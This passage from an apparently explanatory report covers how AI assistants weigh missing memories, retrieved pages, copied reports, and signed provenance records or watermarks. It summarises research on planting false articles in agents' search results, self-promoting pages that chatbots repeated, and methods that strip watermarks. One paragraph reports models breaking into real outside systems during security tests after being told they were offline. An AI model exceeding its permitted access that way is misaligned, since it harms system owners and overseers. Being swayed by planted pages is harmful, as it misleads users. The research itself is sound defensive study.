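| Grok 4, news | Late 2024 | November 2024 | November 2023 |
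| GPT-OSS-120B, news | September 2023 | July 2024 | September 2021 |
| GPT-5, financial | Third quarter of 2024 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, financial | Second quarter of 2021 | December 2023 | First quarter of 2023 |

A model that places its training cutoff too early, as Grok 4 does, may run some unnecessary searches. Placing it too late is more dangerous. Llama 3.3 kept claiming to know financial figures for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. If it assumes its training covered such a period, it will treat its failure to recall a news story as evidence that the story is false.

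The cutoff may not be a single date either. Pęzik and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3's knowledge of news ends in October 2023, more than two years later than Qian and colleagues' estimate for financial figures. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge of news faded in two steps. It declined to answer 29% of questions about events before February 2023, 47% about events between then and December 2024, and 95% about later events.

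Models also misjudge what they know from before the cutoff. GPT-5 chose the right figure for 76% of the financial facts Qian and colleagues used to measure knowledge, but it said it knew only 38% of the full set. When it said it didn't know a figure, it picked the right one 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing.

### What a missing memory is worth

Suppose a user reports an event and the model remembers nothing about it. The likelihood ratio for that missing memory is

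P(no memory | the event happened) / P(no memory | it did not happen)

A model will almost never remember an event that didn't happen, so the denominator is close to 1. The ratio is therefore roughly the share of real events of that kind that the model doesn't remember.

Suppose the model is 80% confident in the report (odds of 4 to 1) before it checks its memory. The table shows how much that confidence should fall if the model doesn't recall the reported event.

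| Reported event | Share of real ones not remembered | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| World-famous event, well before the cutoff | 2% (assumed) | 7% |
| Ordinary news story before the cutoff | 6.5% | 21% |
| Exact financial figure before the cutoff | 46% | 65% |
| Any event after the cutoff | 100% | 80% |

The second row uses the share of questions about earlier news that Grok 4 declined to answer in Pęzik and colleagues' test. The third uses the share of figures that GPT-5 said it didn't know from the period its knowledge covered. For figures from after that period, GPT-5 always said it didn't know. Zhang and Stadie got a similar result in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) when they asked five models about 20 dated events from 2026 without letting them search. Every model answered "unknown" to all 20. Twenty is a small sample, but even if a model could recall 15% of such events,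 failing to recall one would lower its confidence that the event was real only from 80% to 77%.

Maduro's capture was a world-famous event, so if a model thought it happened before its cutoff, its confidence would drop to 7%. The capture actually came more than a year after ChatGPT's cutoff, so the missing memory should not have changed ChatGPT's confidence. A model can avoid most of this error without being sure of the date. If it thinks there is an even chance that the event came after its cutoff, the ratio is the average of 0.02 and 1, or 0.51, and its confidence should fall only to 67%.

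A model may reasonably start below 80%, because the United States rarely captures foreign presidents. But that starting estimate already reflects the rarity, and the model's lack of any memory of the event should not lower it further. The model should also expect to have missed some surprises, since more than a year of news will almost certainly contain several upheavals, even though any particular one is unlikely.

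### Accuracy with a search, and with a false premise

When chatbots do search, they answer most questions about fresh news correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them over 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers wrote 150 five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, and stated the current date in each question. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69%.

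On the questions from the American and Canadian service, the models compared scored 89% to 97% with search. Without search they scored 51% to 61%, even though they still had the date. Guessing would score 20%, so the models could infer some answers from what they already knew. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average.

Only 123 of the audit's 12,600 answers (about 1%) were wrong because a model overrode what it had retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. Of the errors in the audit, these are the most similar to the Maduro error. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the model found nothing useful or found a related page with different details. But few of the stories were probably as surprising as the capture of a president, so models may override what they retrieve more often when the news is that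 surprising.

A chatbot can also fail by believing the user too readily. For four days, the researchers altered one detail in the questions from the American and Canadian service and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question attributed another group's finding to the Heritage Foundation and asked for the percentage.

| Chatbot | Right on ordinary questions, all languages | False premises noticed | Right on false-premise questions |
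|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

The last column probably makes the chatbots look worse than they were. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, also calls that score "abstention" accuracy, which suggests that a chatbot earned the point by declining to answer. If so, a chatbot that helpfully corrected the attribution and then gave the percentage the user wanted would have lost the point. The share of false premises noticed is a better guide, and GPT-5's 36% is poor.

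Newer chatbots may be better at this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported good results on 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, but those questions couldn't show whether the chatbots would also have rejected true stories. A developer who responds to the Maduro case by making a model accept whatever users report would make the false-premise problem worse, so questions based on true stories and questions based on false ones belong in the same test.

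### Genuine articles that look fabricated

Searching helps a model only if it can judge the results. Zhang and Stadie studied AI systems that forecast share prices, sports results, elections and similar events from retrieved news published after the models' cutoffs. They added a fabricated article to the genuine ones, then showed four models each passage alone, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a model was to call a passage fabricated when it was fabricated than when it was genuine.

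| Model | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Ratio for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

If 1% of retrieved articles were fabricated, only about 2% of the articles the four models flagged as fabricated would actually be so. Zhang and Stadie's results show that the models had some ability to tell fabricated articles from genuine news, although the two researchers conclude that they can't. The combined rates give a d′ of about 2.1, far above guessing, and a criterion of about −1, which means the models were much too quick to call a passage fabricated. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. Since the models couldn't check the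 events, they were probably reacting to how the articles were written. Writing style is useful evidence, but a badly written report can be true, and real systems aren't told in advance how many of their articles are fabricated.

The models' suspicions had little effect on their forecasts. When a forecast contradicted the fabricated article, adding the article reversed it 82% of the time for share prices and 74% for the other questions. Repeating a share-price forecast without the article reversed it 17% of the time. The models' written explanations questioned the fabricated event in only 4% to 6% of cases. So a model can rely too much on an article that it would be too suspicious of if asked to judge it.

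Making a system act on such suspicions has large side effects. The strongest combination of defences that Zhang and Stadie tested removed every passage that a model judged fabricated. It also split the news archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each, and took the median. It discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions when there was no fabricated article. Some of those changes were random, since running a similar undefended system twice changed about 9% of decisions.

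Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy when used alone, but the undefended share-price forecasts were right only 48% of the time, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. The filter had a clearer effect on confidence. With it on, only 37% of the confident forecasts stayed confident and kept the same direction. In a news assistant, the same filter could undo the benefit of searching. The assistant might find the reports of Maduro's capture, discard many of them as fabricated, and be left with too little evidence to confirm the capture.

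An agent can make the same error about its own surroundings. In September 2026, Anthropic described four security tests in which its models broke into real outside systems after being told that they had no internet access. It found that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Missing memory can't fully explain this, because separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were much more likely to read the same evidence as real when they saw it outside the task.

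### Before denying an event

These results suggest a procedure for any assistant or agent that deals with recent events:

1. *State the current date and the model's cutoff in the prompt.* The model can then work out that a recent event falls outside its memory. The date must be correct. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome already fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. What a model says it knows can therefore depend heavily on the date in the prompt.
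2. *Treat absence from memory as weak evidence.* For events after the cutoff it should count for nothing. For the year or two before, it should count for little, because knowledge of that period may be patchy.
3. *Search before denying.* If a draft answer says that a reported event didn't happen, or that the user is mistaken about recent news, the system should run a search, even if its router saw no need for one. Ranking and corroborating the pages it finds is a further task.
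4. *Say "I cannot confirm this" when the evidence is missing.* "This did not happen" requires evidence against the event, such as reliable reports that contradict it.

The same formula applies when a search finds nothing. If a search would find reports of a real event 95% of the time, finding none has a ratio of about 0.05 and should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 17%. Searches would normally be that reliable within hours of a president's capture. For a local accident that a search would find only half the time, confidence should fall only to 67%. The six chatbots averaged 79% on Hindi questions and at least 89% in every other language, mostly because their searches missed the right Hindi articles. An empty search is therefore weaker evidence against an event in an Indian village than against one in an Ohio town.

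The wording in the fourth step can also go wrong. Answering "I cannot confirm this" to everything is still blanket distrust, even if it is more polite. A model that has good reports of an event should confirm that it happened, and a model that finds a mistake in the question should say what the mistake is.

To test the procedure, developers could collect 100 surprising real events from after the model's cutoff and write 100 equally surprising invented ones. They should ask the model about all 200, first without search and then with it. Without search, "I cannot confirm this" is usually the best answer to both kinds. With search, the model should confirm most of the real events and reject or decline to confirm the invented ones. Developers should separately count the real events the model wrongly denies, the invented events it wrongly confirms, and the real events it correctly confirms. They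 need the third count because a model that never confirms or denies anything would make neither mistake.

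## Adjusting what a retrieval system finds and how the model weighs it

Before a model answers from retrieved pages, the system around it chooses which pages to fetch, how to rank them, and what to tell the model about each one. Then the model, or other software, has to combine conflicting pages. Developers can change all of this without retraining the model, so retrieval is usually the first place to try correcting how much the model trusts its sources.

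### When only one page has an answer

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the story within 24 hours. During the interview, the host searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, another of Germain's inventions, and Google's AI summary included praise for fictional officers.

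Better ranking would not have helped, because nobody else had written about either subject. Companies exploit the same weakness for money. Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

A system can at least detect when all its support comes from one site. It can then search again for things that would exist if the claim were true, such as the contest's organiser or a local news report. If it finds none, it should tell the user that the only source is the winner's own website.

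### Do search systems favour AI-written text?

Most modern systems fetch pages with a *retriever*, a model that turns the question and each page into a list of numbers and picks the pages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. A common explanation was that AI text is more predictable, and that retrievers wrongly score predictable text as more relevant.

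*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduces the original result with four retrievers but traces the preference to their training. All four were trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. Before that training, the score of one of them, Contriever, for putting the right passage first on a set of scientific claims was 27.7 for human versions and 22.7 for AI versions. After training, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0.

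Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 comparisons, though some differences were not statistically significant. On average, AI versions took about 55% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. General-purpose retrievers gave mixed results, and one, BCE, strongly favoured human text on most datasets. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that older keyword-based systems also vary.

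Huang and colleagues think the bias arises because the passages people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest, and AI text shares both properties. A retriever can therefore learn to reward polish. Predictability itself explains very little, since its positive correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about 0.02 to 0.03. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for this explanation. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways, by balancing the training examples so that polish no longer predicted relevance and by removing the part associated with polish from the numbers that represent each page.

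Evidence is less settled on whether the models that read the pages prefer AI-written text. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites earlier findings that models choose AI-written text over human text, and sometimes favour generated passages even when these are wrong. In its own tests, where models rewrote retrieved documents, the apparent preference mostly reflected how much of the original information each rewrite kept. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models prefer AI text, but with no detectable extra preference for their own writing.

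A retriever's preference for AI text does little harm if the AI version is accurate. It does more harm when the top five results are all polished AI rewrites of one report, leaving out the report itself and any sources that disagree with it. Developers can test for this preference by having their retriever rank paired human and AI versions of the same pages.

### Ranking by reliability as well as similarity

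A retriever that ranks only by similarity treats a clinical guideline and an anonymous post on the same subject alike. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple correction:

score = similarity × λ

Here λ is a *reliability prior*, a number that depends on the type of source and multiplies the similarity score. (On a log scale, the prior is added to similarity.) They set λ by judgement, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.5 then scores 0.475 and ranks above an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

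They tried this on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false medical claims written to match the test questions. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, applied the formula and kept the best five. The share of those five that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%.

The false documents were harder to remove. They filled 16 of the 50 places before the change and 14 after it. Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. Every question still had at least one false document in its top five. One likely reason is that a false page on the right subject can outscore a reputable page on the wrong one. A false page with a similarity of 0.7 and a λ of 0.4 scores 0.28, while an off-topic government page with a similarity of 0.2 scores only 0.18.

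The study used ten questions and no significance tests, so its results are only suggestive. Even the gain in relevance may not carry over to other collections. The prior contains no information about a page's subject, so it probably helped because most of the relevant documents happened to come from highly rated types of source. The method also depends on honest labels, and false pages with better labels were harder to suppress. Signed records, the subject of the next section, can make some labels harder to fake.

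I would also change the prior for AI-generated pages. It ranks pages disclosed as AI-written below pages of unknown origin, which rewards publishers for hiding AI authorship. The fact-checks of AI-written web pages suggested that AI authorship alone is a poor reason to expect errors. I would instead base λ on the publisher's record of accuracy and corrections.

### What models do with an unreliable page

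Ranking determines what a model reads, but the model may still give a bad page too much weight. For *The SMeL Test* (2025), Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. They labelled each document with a web address or as unknown, and told models to ignore untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

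1. Answer a question when only an unreliable document contains an answer. The model should decline.
2. Answer when a reliable and an unreliable document disagree.
3. Write a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, using only the reliable one.

The table shows how often three of the models failed. The ranges cover different sources or pairs of sources.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
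|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unreliable document | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Two documents that disagree | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

No model consistently kept the unreliable source out of its summaries. But o3, which nearly always repeated an unreliable document when it had nothing else, usually chose the reliable one when the two disagreed. Retrieving a reliable page may therefore help more than a warning about unreliable ones. This also fits the hot dog story, where there was no reliable page to retrieve.

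The models often identified the problem. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. The tests of source weight showed the same gap between judging a source and using that judgement, as asking models to rate each source first helped only a little.

The summary scores are somewhat harsh. The grader counted any fact from the unreliable document as a failure, apparently even if the summary attributed it to its source, and including a detail from Reddit isn't always wrong. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

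Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested agents that could run their own searches. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and asked 587 questions that required combining several articles. In half the trials, they put one new false article at the top of the agent's first search results. The agent could then search and read freely for up to 100 rounds.

| Who answered | Correct without the planted page | Correct with it |
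|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 hardly searched more when its results included the false page, averaging 6.61 tool calls instead of 6.45. The models also stayed confident in their wrong answers. People did better with the same search tool, without knowing whether their results included a planted page, so the questions were clearly answerable. But the human sample was small and covered only one world, so it is a poor measure of how far people outperform models.

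By design, 43% of the websites were unreliable. Unlike the other false pages, the planted page was written to fit the question's topic and always appeared first. Because Shah and Ozgur never placed it lower, the experiment can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its detail and close match to the question. They hypothesize that agents treat a high rank as a sign of truth.

Developers can require an agent to find a second, independent source before it answers. This should help with agents that stop after one or two calls, but more searching isn't always enough. GPT-5 once made 162 calls to build a timeline and still got the order wrong. The tests used a plain prompt and models that are now at least a year old, so a current agent with a required second search could do much better.

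### Telling the model why pages disagree

Pages often disagree even when nobody meant to mislead. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), experts sorted 458 questions by how each question's Google results related to one another.

| Relationship between the results | Questions | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combines them |
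| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Uses the newest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false page |

The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these aren't the proportions in everyday searches. Still, a system that treated every contradiction as a sign of fabrication would have been wrong about nearly all of them. For example, an old page giving a lower number of recognised exoplanets was probably right at the time.

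Telling models how their sources conflicted raised the share of answers that handled the conflict properly by 24 percentage points on average. When models had to identify the type of conflict themselves before answering, the gain was only 9 points, partly because even the best model identified it correctly just 65% of the time. Every page should therefore come with its publication date and web address. The model also needs a long enough passage, because short search snippets can make sources seem to conflict when they don't. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates referred to different events.

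A general request for balance seems to do less. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of claims in an answer that some retrieved pages support and others contradict. Lower scores are better, and acknowledging the disagreement lowers an answer's score. On 100 questions with conflicting pages, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 51.3% with an ordinary prompt and 50.2% with the prompt that asked most strongly for balance. Qwen3-32B's score was slightly worse with that prompt than with the ordinary one.

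### Two reports, or one report twice

Two independent reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, which is enough to raise a model's confidence in a claim from 50% to 94%. If the second report is a copy of the first, the combined ratio is still 4, and the model's confidence should rise only to 80%.

Usually the model can't be sure whether a page is a copy. Let q be the probability that it is, and let a and b be the probabilities that an independent page would report the event if it did and didn't happen. If copying doesn't depend on whether the story is true, then

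ratio for the second page = [q + (1 − q) × a] / [q + (1 − q) × b]

The table uses a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and the model starts at even odds.

| Chance that the second page is a copy | Its ratio | Combined ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 16 | 94% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6 | 86% |
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

Even a 20% chance of copying removes much of the second page's value as evidence. The loss is greater for events that few pages would cover independently. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.02, a 50% chance of copying lowers the second page's ratio from 4 to about 1.06.

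Copies used to be fairly easy to spot because they shared whole sentences. Now a language model can rewrite an article in ten styles, with new headlines and a different order of facts, for almost nothing. A system that looks only for matching text would count ten sources. Other signs of a common origin can survive rewriting:

- The pages share a mistake, an odd rounding or the same fragment of a quotation. Shared correct facts are weaker evidence of copying, because independent reporters would get those right too.
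- All the pages appeared after one original and add nothing that it lacks, such as another witness or a new photo.
- Their links and citations lead back to the same page.
- The sites have the same owner, or published the same series of stories in the same order.

A forger can invent a different witness for each copy, so the absence of these signs doesn't prove that reports are independent. Separately written reports also aren't independent if they all rely on one press release.

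The hot dog story shows how quickly apparent support can build up. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris, but a chatbot still named Germain the champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, the system counted a debunking as support. ChatGPT did trace the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source", but only after a Gizmodo writer pressed it for real information. The debunking was already online by then, which may have helped.

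Formal methods for combining pages can produce the same error. In *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026), a small model scores how strongly each page supports each possible answer. The system turns those scores into belief in each answer, plus a remainder for uncertainty, and combines the pages one by one. When pages conflict, it moves 60% of the conflicting belief into uncertainty. It answers directly if the final uncertainty is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is higher.

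Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and each page puts 0.75 on one answer and 0.25 on uncertainty. Combining one page for A with one for B gives 0.30 to each answer and leaves an uncertainty of 0.40, so the system describes the disagreement. Adding a reworded copy of the page for A raises belief in A to 0.68 and lowers uncertainty to about 0.24, so the system answers A outright. The method deliberately groups different wordings of the same answer, which is sensible, but its formulas don't account for copying. It should merge suspected copies into one page before it combines anything.

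On a set of questions with ambiguous or contradictory pages, the method lowered the share of responses with unsupported claims to 34.8%, from 45.3% for the best rival system. It also declined to give a definite answer 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the rival. If none of those non-answers contained unsupported claims, the share among the remaining answers fell only from about 60% to 57%. Most of the reduction seems to come from answering less often, though declining is often right when pages conflict, and another measure of factual accuracy did improve.

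### Removing a page or giving it less weight

A hard filter removes a page before the model sees it, while weighting keeps the page and limits its influence. Filtering out a page is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, regardless of its content.

Weighting works better than filtering when most of the available pages are of mixed quality, as with local events and breaking news. A forum post with a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, but several independent ones can matter. Filters also discard true reports. In the share-price forecasts, filtering removed 39% of the genuine news. This makes an empty result harder to interpret, because the system may have discarded the only reports of a real event.

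A filter is better when a page provides almost no evidence, for example because its author profits from the answer and can publish unlimited copies. It is also better when good sources are plentiful and a mistake would be serious. An assistant answering questions about drug doses loses little by reading only official guidance and medical references.

The SMeL results add a practical reason to filter, since models often can't ignore a page once they have read it. One compromise is to have a separate model extract each page's claim, date and origin, and have ordinary software group the copies and multiply the ratios. The answering model then receives the result and a short list of sources instead of five persuasive articles. The extraction step can still make mistakes, but developers can test it separately.

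### Five pages about a flooded depot

Suppose a customer says her parcel got soaked when the courier's depot flooded on Tuesday. The refund agent searches for the flood and finds five pages. The reliability priors in this example come from Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Page | Similarity | λ | Ranking score | Ratio taken alone | Ratio used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
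| Unknown site, polished article about the flood | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| Blog post about the flood | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| Local news site, with a reporter at the depot | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 12 | 12 |
| Anonymous forum post with a photo of water | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Courier's status page, "operating normally" | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first two pages appeared hours after the local news report. Both repeat its misspelling of the depot manager's name and add no new facts, so the agent treats them as copies and gives them a ratio of 1. The forum photo shows a part of the building that the news report doesn't mention, so it seems independent, but it could be fake or show an earlier flood. The courier would post "operating normally" on 90% of days without a flood and, because status pages are often out of date, on 30% of days with one. That gives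 a ratio of 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3.

The agent starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, because customers sometimes mention floods that didn't happen. The five pages multiply those odds by

12 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 × 1/3 = 6

The odds become 6 to 4, so the agent's credence in the flood is 60%. If it had treated all five pages as independent, the combined ratio would have been 48 and its credence 92%. A hard filter that kept only pages with a λ of at least 0.7 would have left the news site and the courier, giving a combined ratio of 4 and a credence of 50%.

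Ranking matters if the agent reads only three pages. Ranking by similarity alone would give it the news report and its two copies, so it would never see the courier's denial and would reach 75% even if it handled the copies correctly. Using the ranking score would give it the news report, the blog and the courier's page, and it would reach 50%.

At 60% credence, the agent's best next step is to look for evidence that doesn't come from the news report, such as the fire service's list of call-outs. If it finds an independent record with a likelihood ratio of 4, its credence should rise to 86%.

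## Using signed records and watermarks as evidence of origin

When a cheat uses a generator that fools detectors, a model's judgment that a photo is real should raise the refund agent's confidence in it only from 75% to 76%. Evidence of where the file came from can be more informative, because it doesn't depend on how the picture looks. A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file that describes how, when and with what tool someone made or edited it. A *watermark* is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels.

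The main standard for provenance records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. The best-known watermark is Google's SynthID.

### Signing a photo and checking it

Suppose the customer photographs her crushed box with a phone that supports Content Credentials.

1. *The phone writes a manifest.* This is a list of statements about the file, for example that a camera captured it at 9:14 that morning.
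2. *The phone computes a hash of the image.* A hash is a short number calculated from the image data, and changing even one pixel produces a different hash. The phone puts it in the manifest. The calculation leaves out the manifest itself, as the technical site imgkey explains, so attaching the manifest doesn't change the hash.
3. *The phone signs the manifest.* It uses a secret key to make a signature that anyone can check with a matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a named signer, such as the phone's manufacturer.
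4. *Editing software adds another manifest.* If the customer crops the photo in an app that supports the standard, the app records the crop, computes a new hash and signs with its own key.
5. *The shop's software checks the file.* It recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate is on a list of trusted signers and whether anyone has revoked it.

The checking service in OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives one of four results for a file's record: trusted, valid, invalid or not present. "Valid" means that the hash and signature match, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on a list of trusted signers. A fake can have a valid record, because anyone can create a key and sign with it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the signer's identity, so a valid record from an unknown signer is very weak evidence of the file's origin.

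An invalid record doesn't prove forgery either. If the customer crops the photo in an app that doesn't support the standard, the hash will no longer match.

A trusted record from a camera shows that the camera produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, apart from any edits the record lists. It doesn't show how the scene in the photo came about, so if a customer crushed a box herself and photographed the damage, the photo would still have a valid record.

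An agent also has to read what the record contains, because trusted Content Credentials can identify an image as AI-generated, as ChatGPT's do. An agent that took any trusted record as a sign of authenticity would accept those images as authentic. It can also easily make the opposite mistake and overlook a camera photo's signed record, because OpenAI's service returns "detected" only for AI images that OpenAI signed. The service returns "not detected" for both a signed camera photo and a file with no record, so the software has to read the fields for the signer and the record's status to tell them apart.

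### Hiding a mark in the pixels

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's image watermark works. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called an encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark. Developers train the decoder on marked and unmarked pictures, including distorted copies, so that it learns to find the mark in compressed, cropped or rotated images. The mark can also carry a short hidden message, such as which company's generator made the picture.

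The developers then choose the score above which the decoder reports a mark. In Google's tests of the version it offers to partners, they set this threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks across 30 kinds of everyday change, and 99.7% when each change was at its harshest. The best rival system found 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively.

Those tests didn't include deliberate attacks. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 method called MarkNull that can strip watermarks from AI images, and Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible.

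A detected SynthID mark is strong evidence that a participating company's AI made or edited at least part of the picture. It doesn't show whether the accompanying claim is true, since a news site can illustrate an accurate report with a marked image. A post with an AI label can also make a false claim. Chinese authorities detained a man who published a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post had an AI label. A mark is most useful when somebody presents a picture as a photograph, as in July 2026, when Google's detector helped debunk a fake photo of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital.

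### Cameras, generators and platforms in late 2026

Far more products now mark AI images than sign real photos. By May 2026, Google had put its SynthID watermark in over 100 billion images and videos, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026).

| Product | What it attaches | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Google's generators | SynthID, and Content Credentials from a growing number of tools | Images, video and audio |
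| OpenAI's image generators | Content Credentials and SynthID | Images from ChatGPT, Codex and the developer service |
| OpenAI's audio tools | SynthID | Supported audio, since July 2026 |
| Google's Pixel 10 phone | Content Credentials | Photos, with video announced in May 2026 |
| Some Sony cameras | Content Credentials | Still photos only |

Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as SynthID partners. Apple's plans for its cameras matter more for refund photos because so many customers use iPhones. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) reports that Apple is engaging with efforts to prove authenticity, but this is much less than signing every iPhone photo.

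Many records disappear before anyone checks them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all remove or break the record, but it doesn't estimate how often. Some platforms are starting to use the records, and Google said in May that Instagram would label photos and videos with a camera's credentials. A shop can measure how often its refund form loses records by submitting 100 signed photos and counting how many arrive with a trusted record.

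Google's Gemini app can check for both SynthID and Content Credentials. Google's separate SynthID Detector opened to everyone on October 7 (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*), but it recognises only marks from Google and its partners. OpenAI's tool recognises only OpenAI's own images and audio, and EBU Spotlight, a verification site run by European public broadcasters, notes that it can't check video.

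Most language models can't read a photo's provenance record, because they receive only the pixels. The system around the model has to run the check, and it should pass on the checker's own output, not another chatbot's answer. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, so its answer may be partly a visual guess. The model should also ignore any "verified" badge inside the picture, since a forger can draw one.

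### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that systems launched from August 2, 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until December 2. Since August 2, businesses that use AI have also had to label content that looks authentic but isn't, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's detailed code of practice on marking is voluntary.

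These duties apply to AI output and don't require cameras to sign anything, so they should increase the share of synthetic images with a mark but not the share of authentic photos with a signed record. They will do less to stop determined fraudsters. SynthID adds its mark after the picture is finished, so anyone running a downloaded generator can skip that step.

Text is harder to mark. In October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) described text watermarks as an early technology with "significant limitations", and OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's tests show editing can weaken the mark. A shop can't yet rely on watermarks to tell whether AI wrote a customer's message, but this matters little, because an honest customer may well ask ChatGPT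 to write her complaint.

### What a missing record is worth

Suppose 10% of authentic photos and 0.5% of fabricated ones reach the agent with a trusted camera record. (All the shares in this calculation are illustrative.) Then

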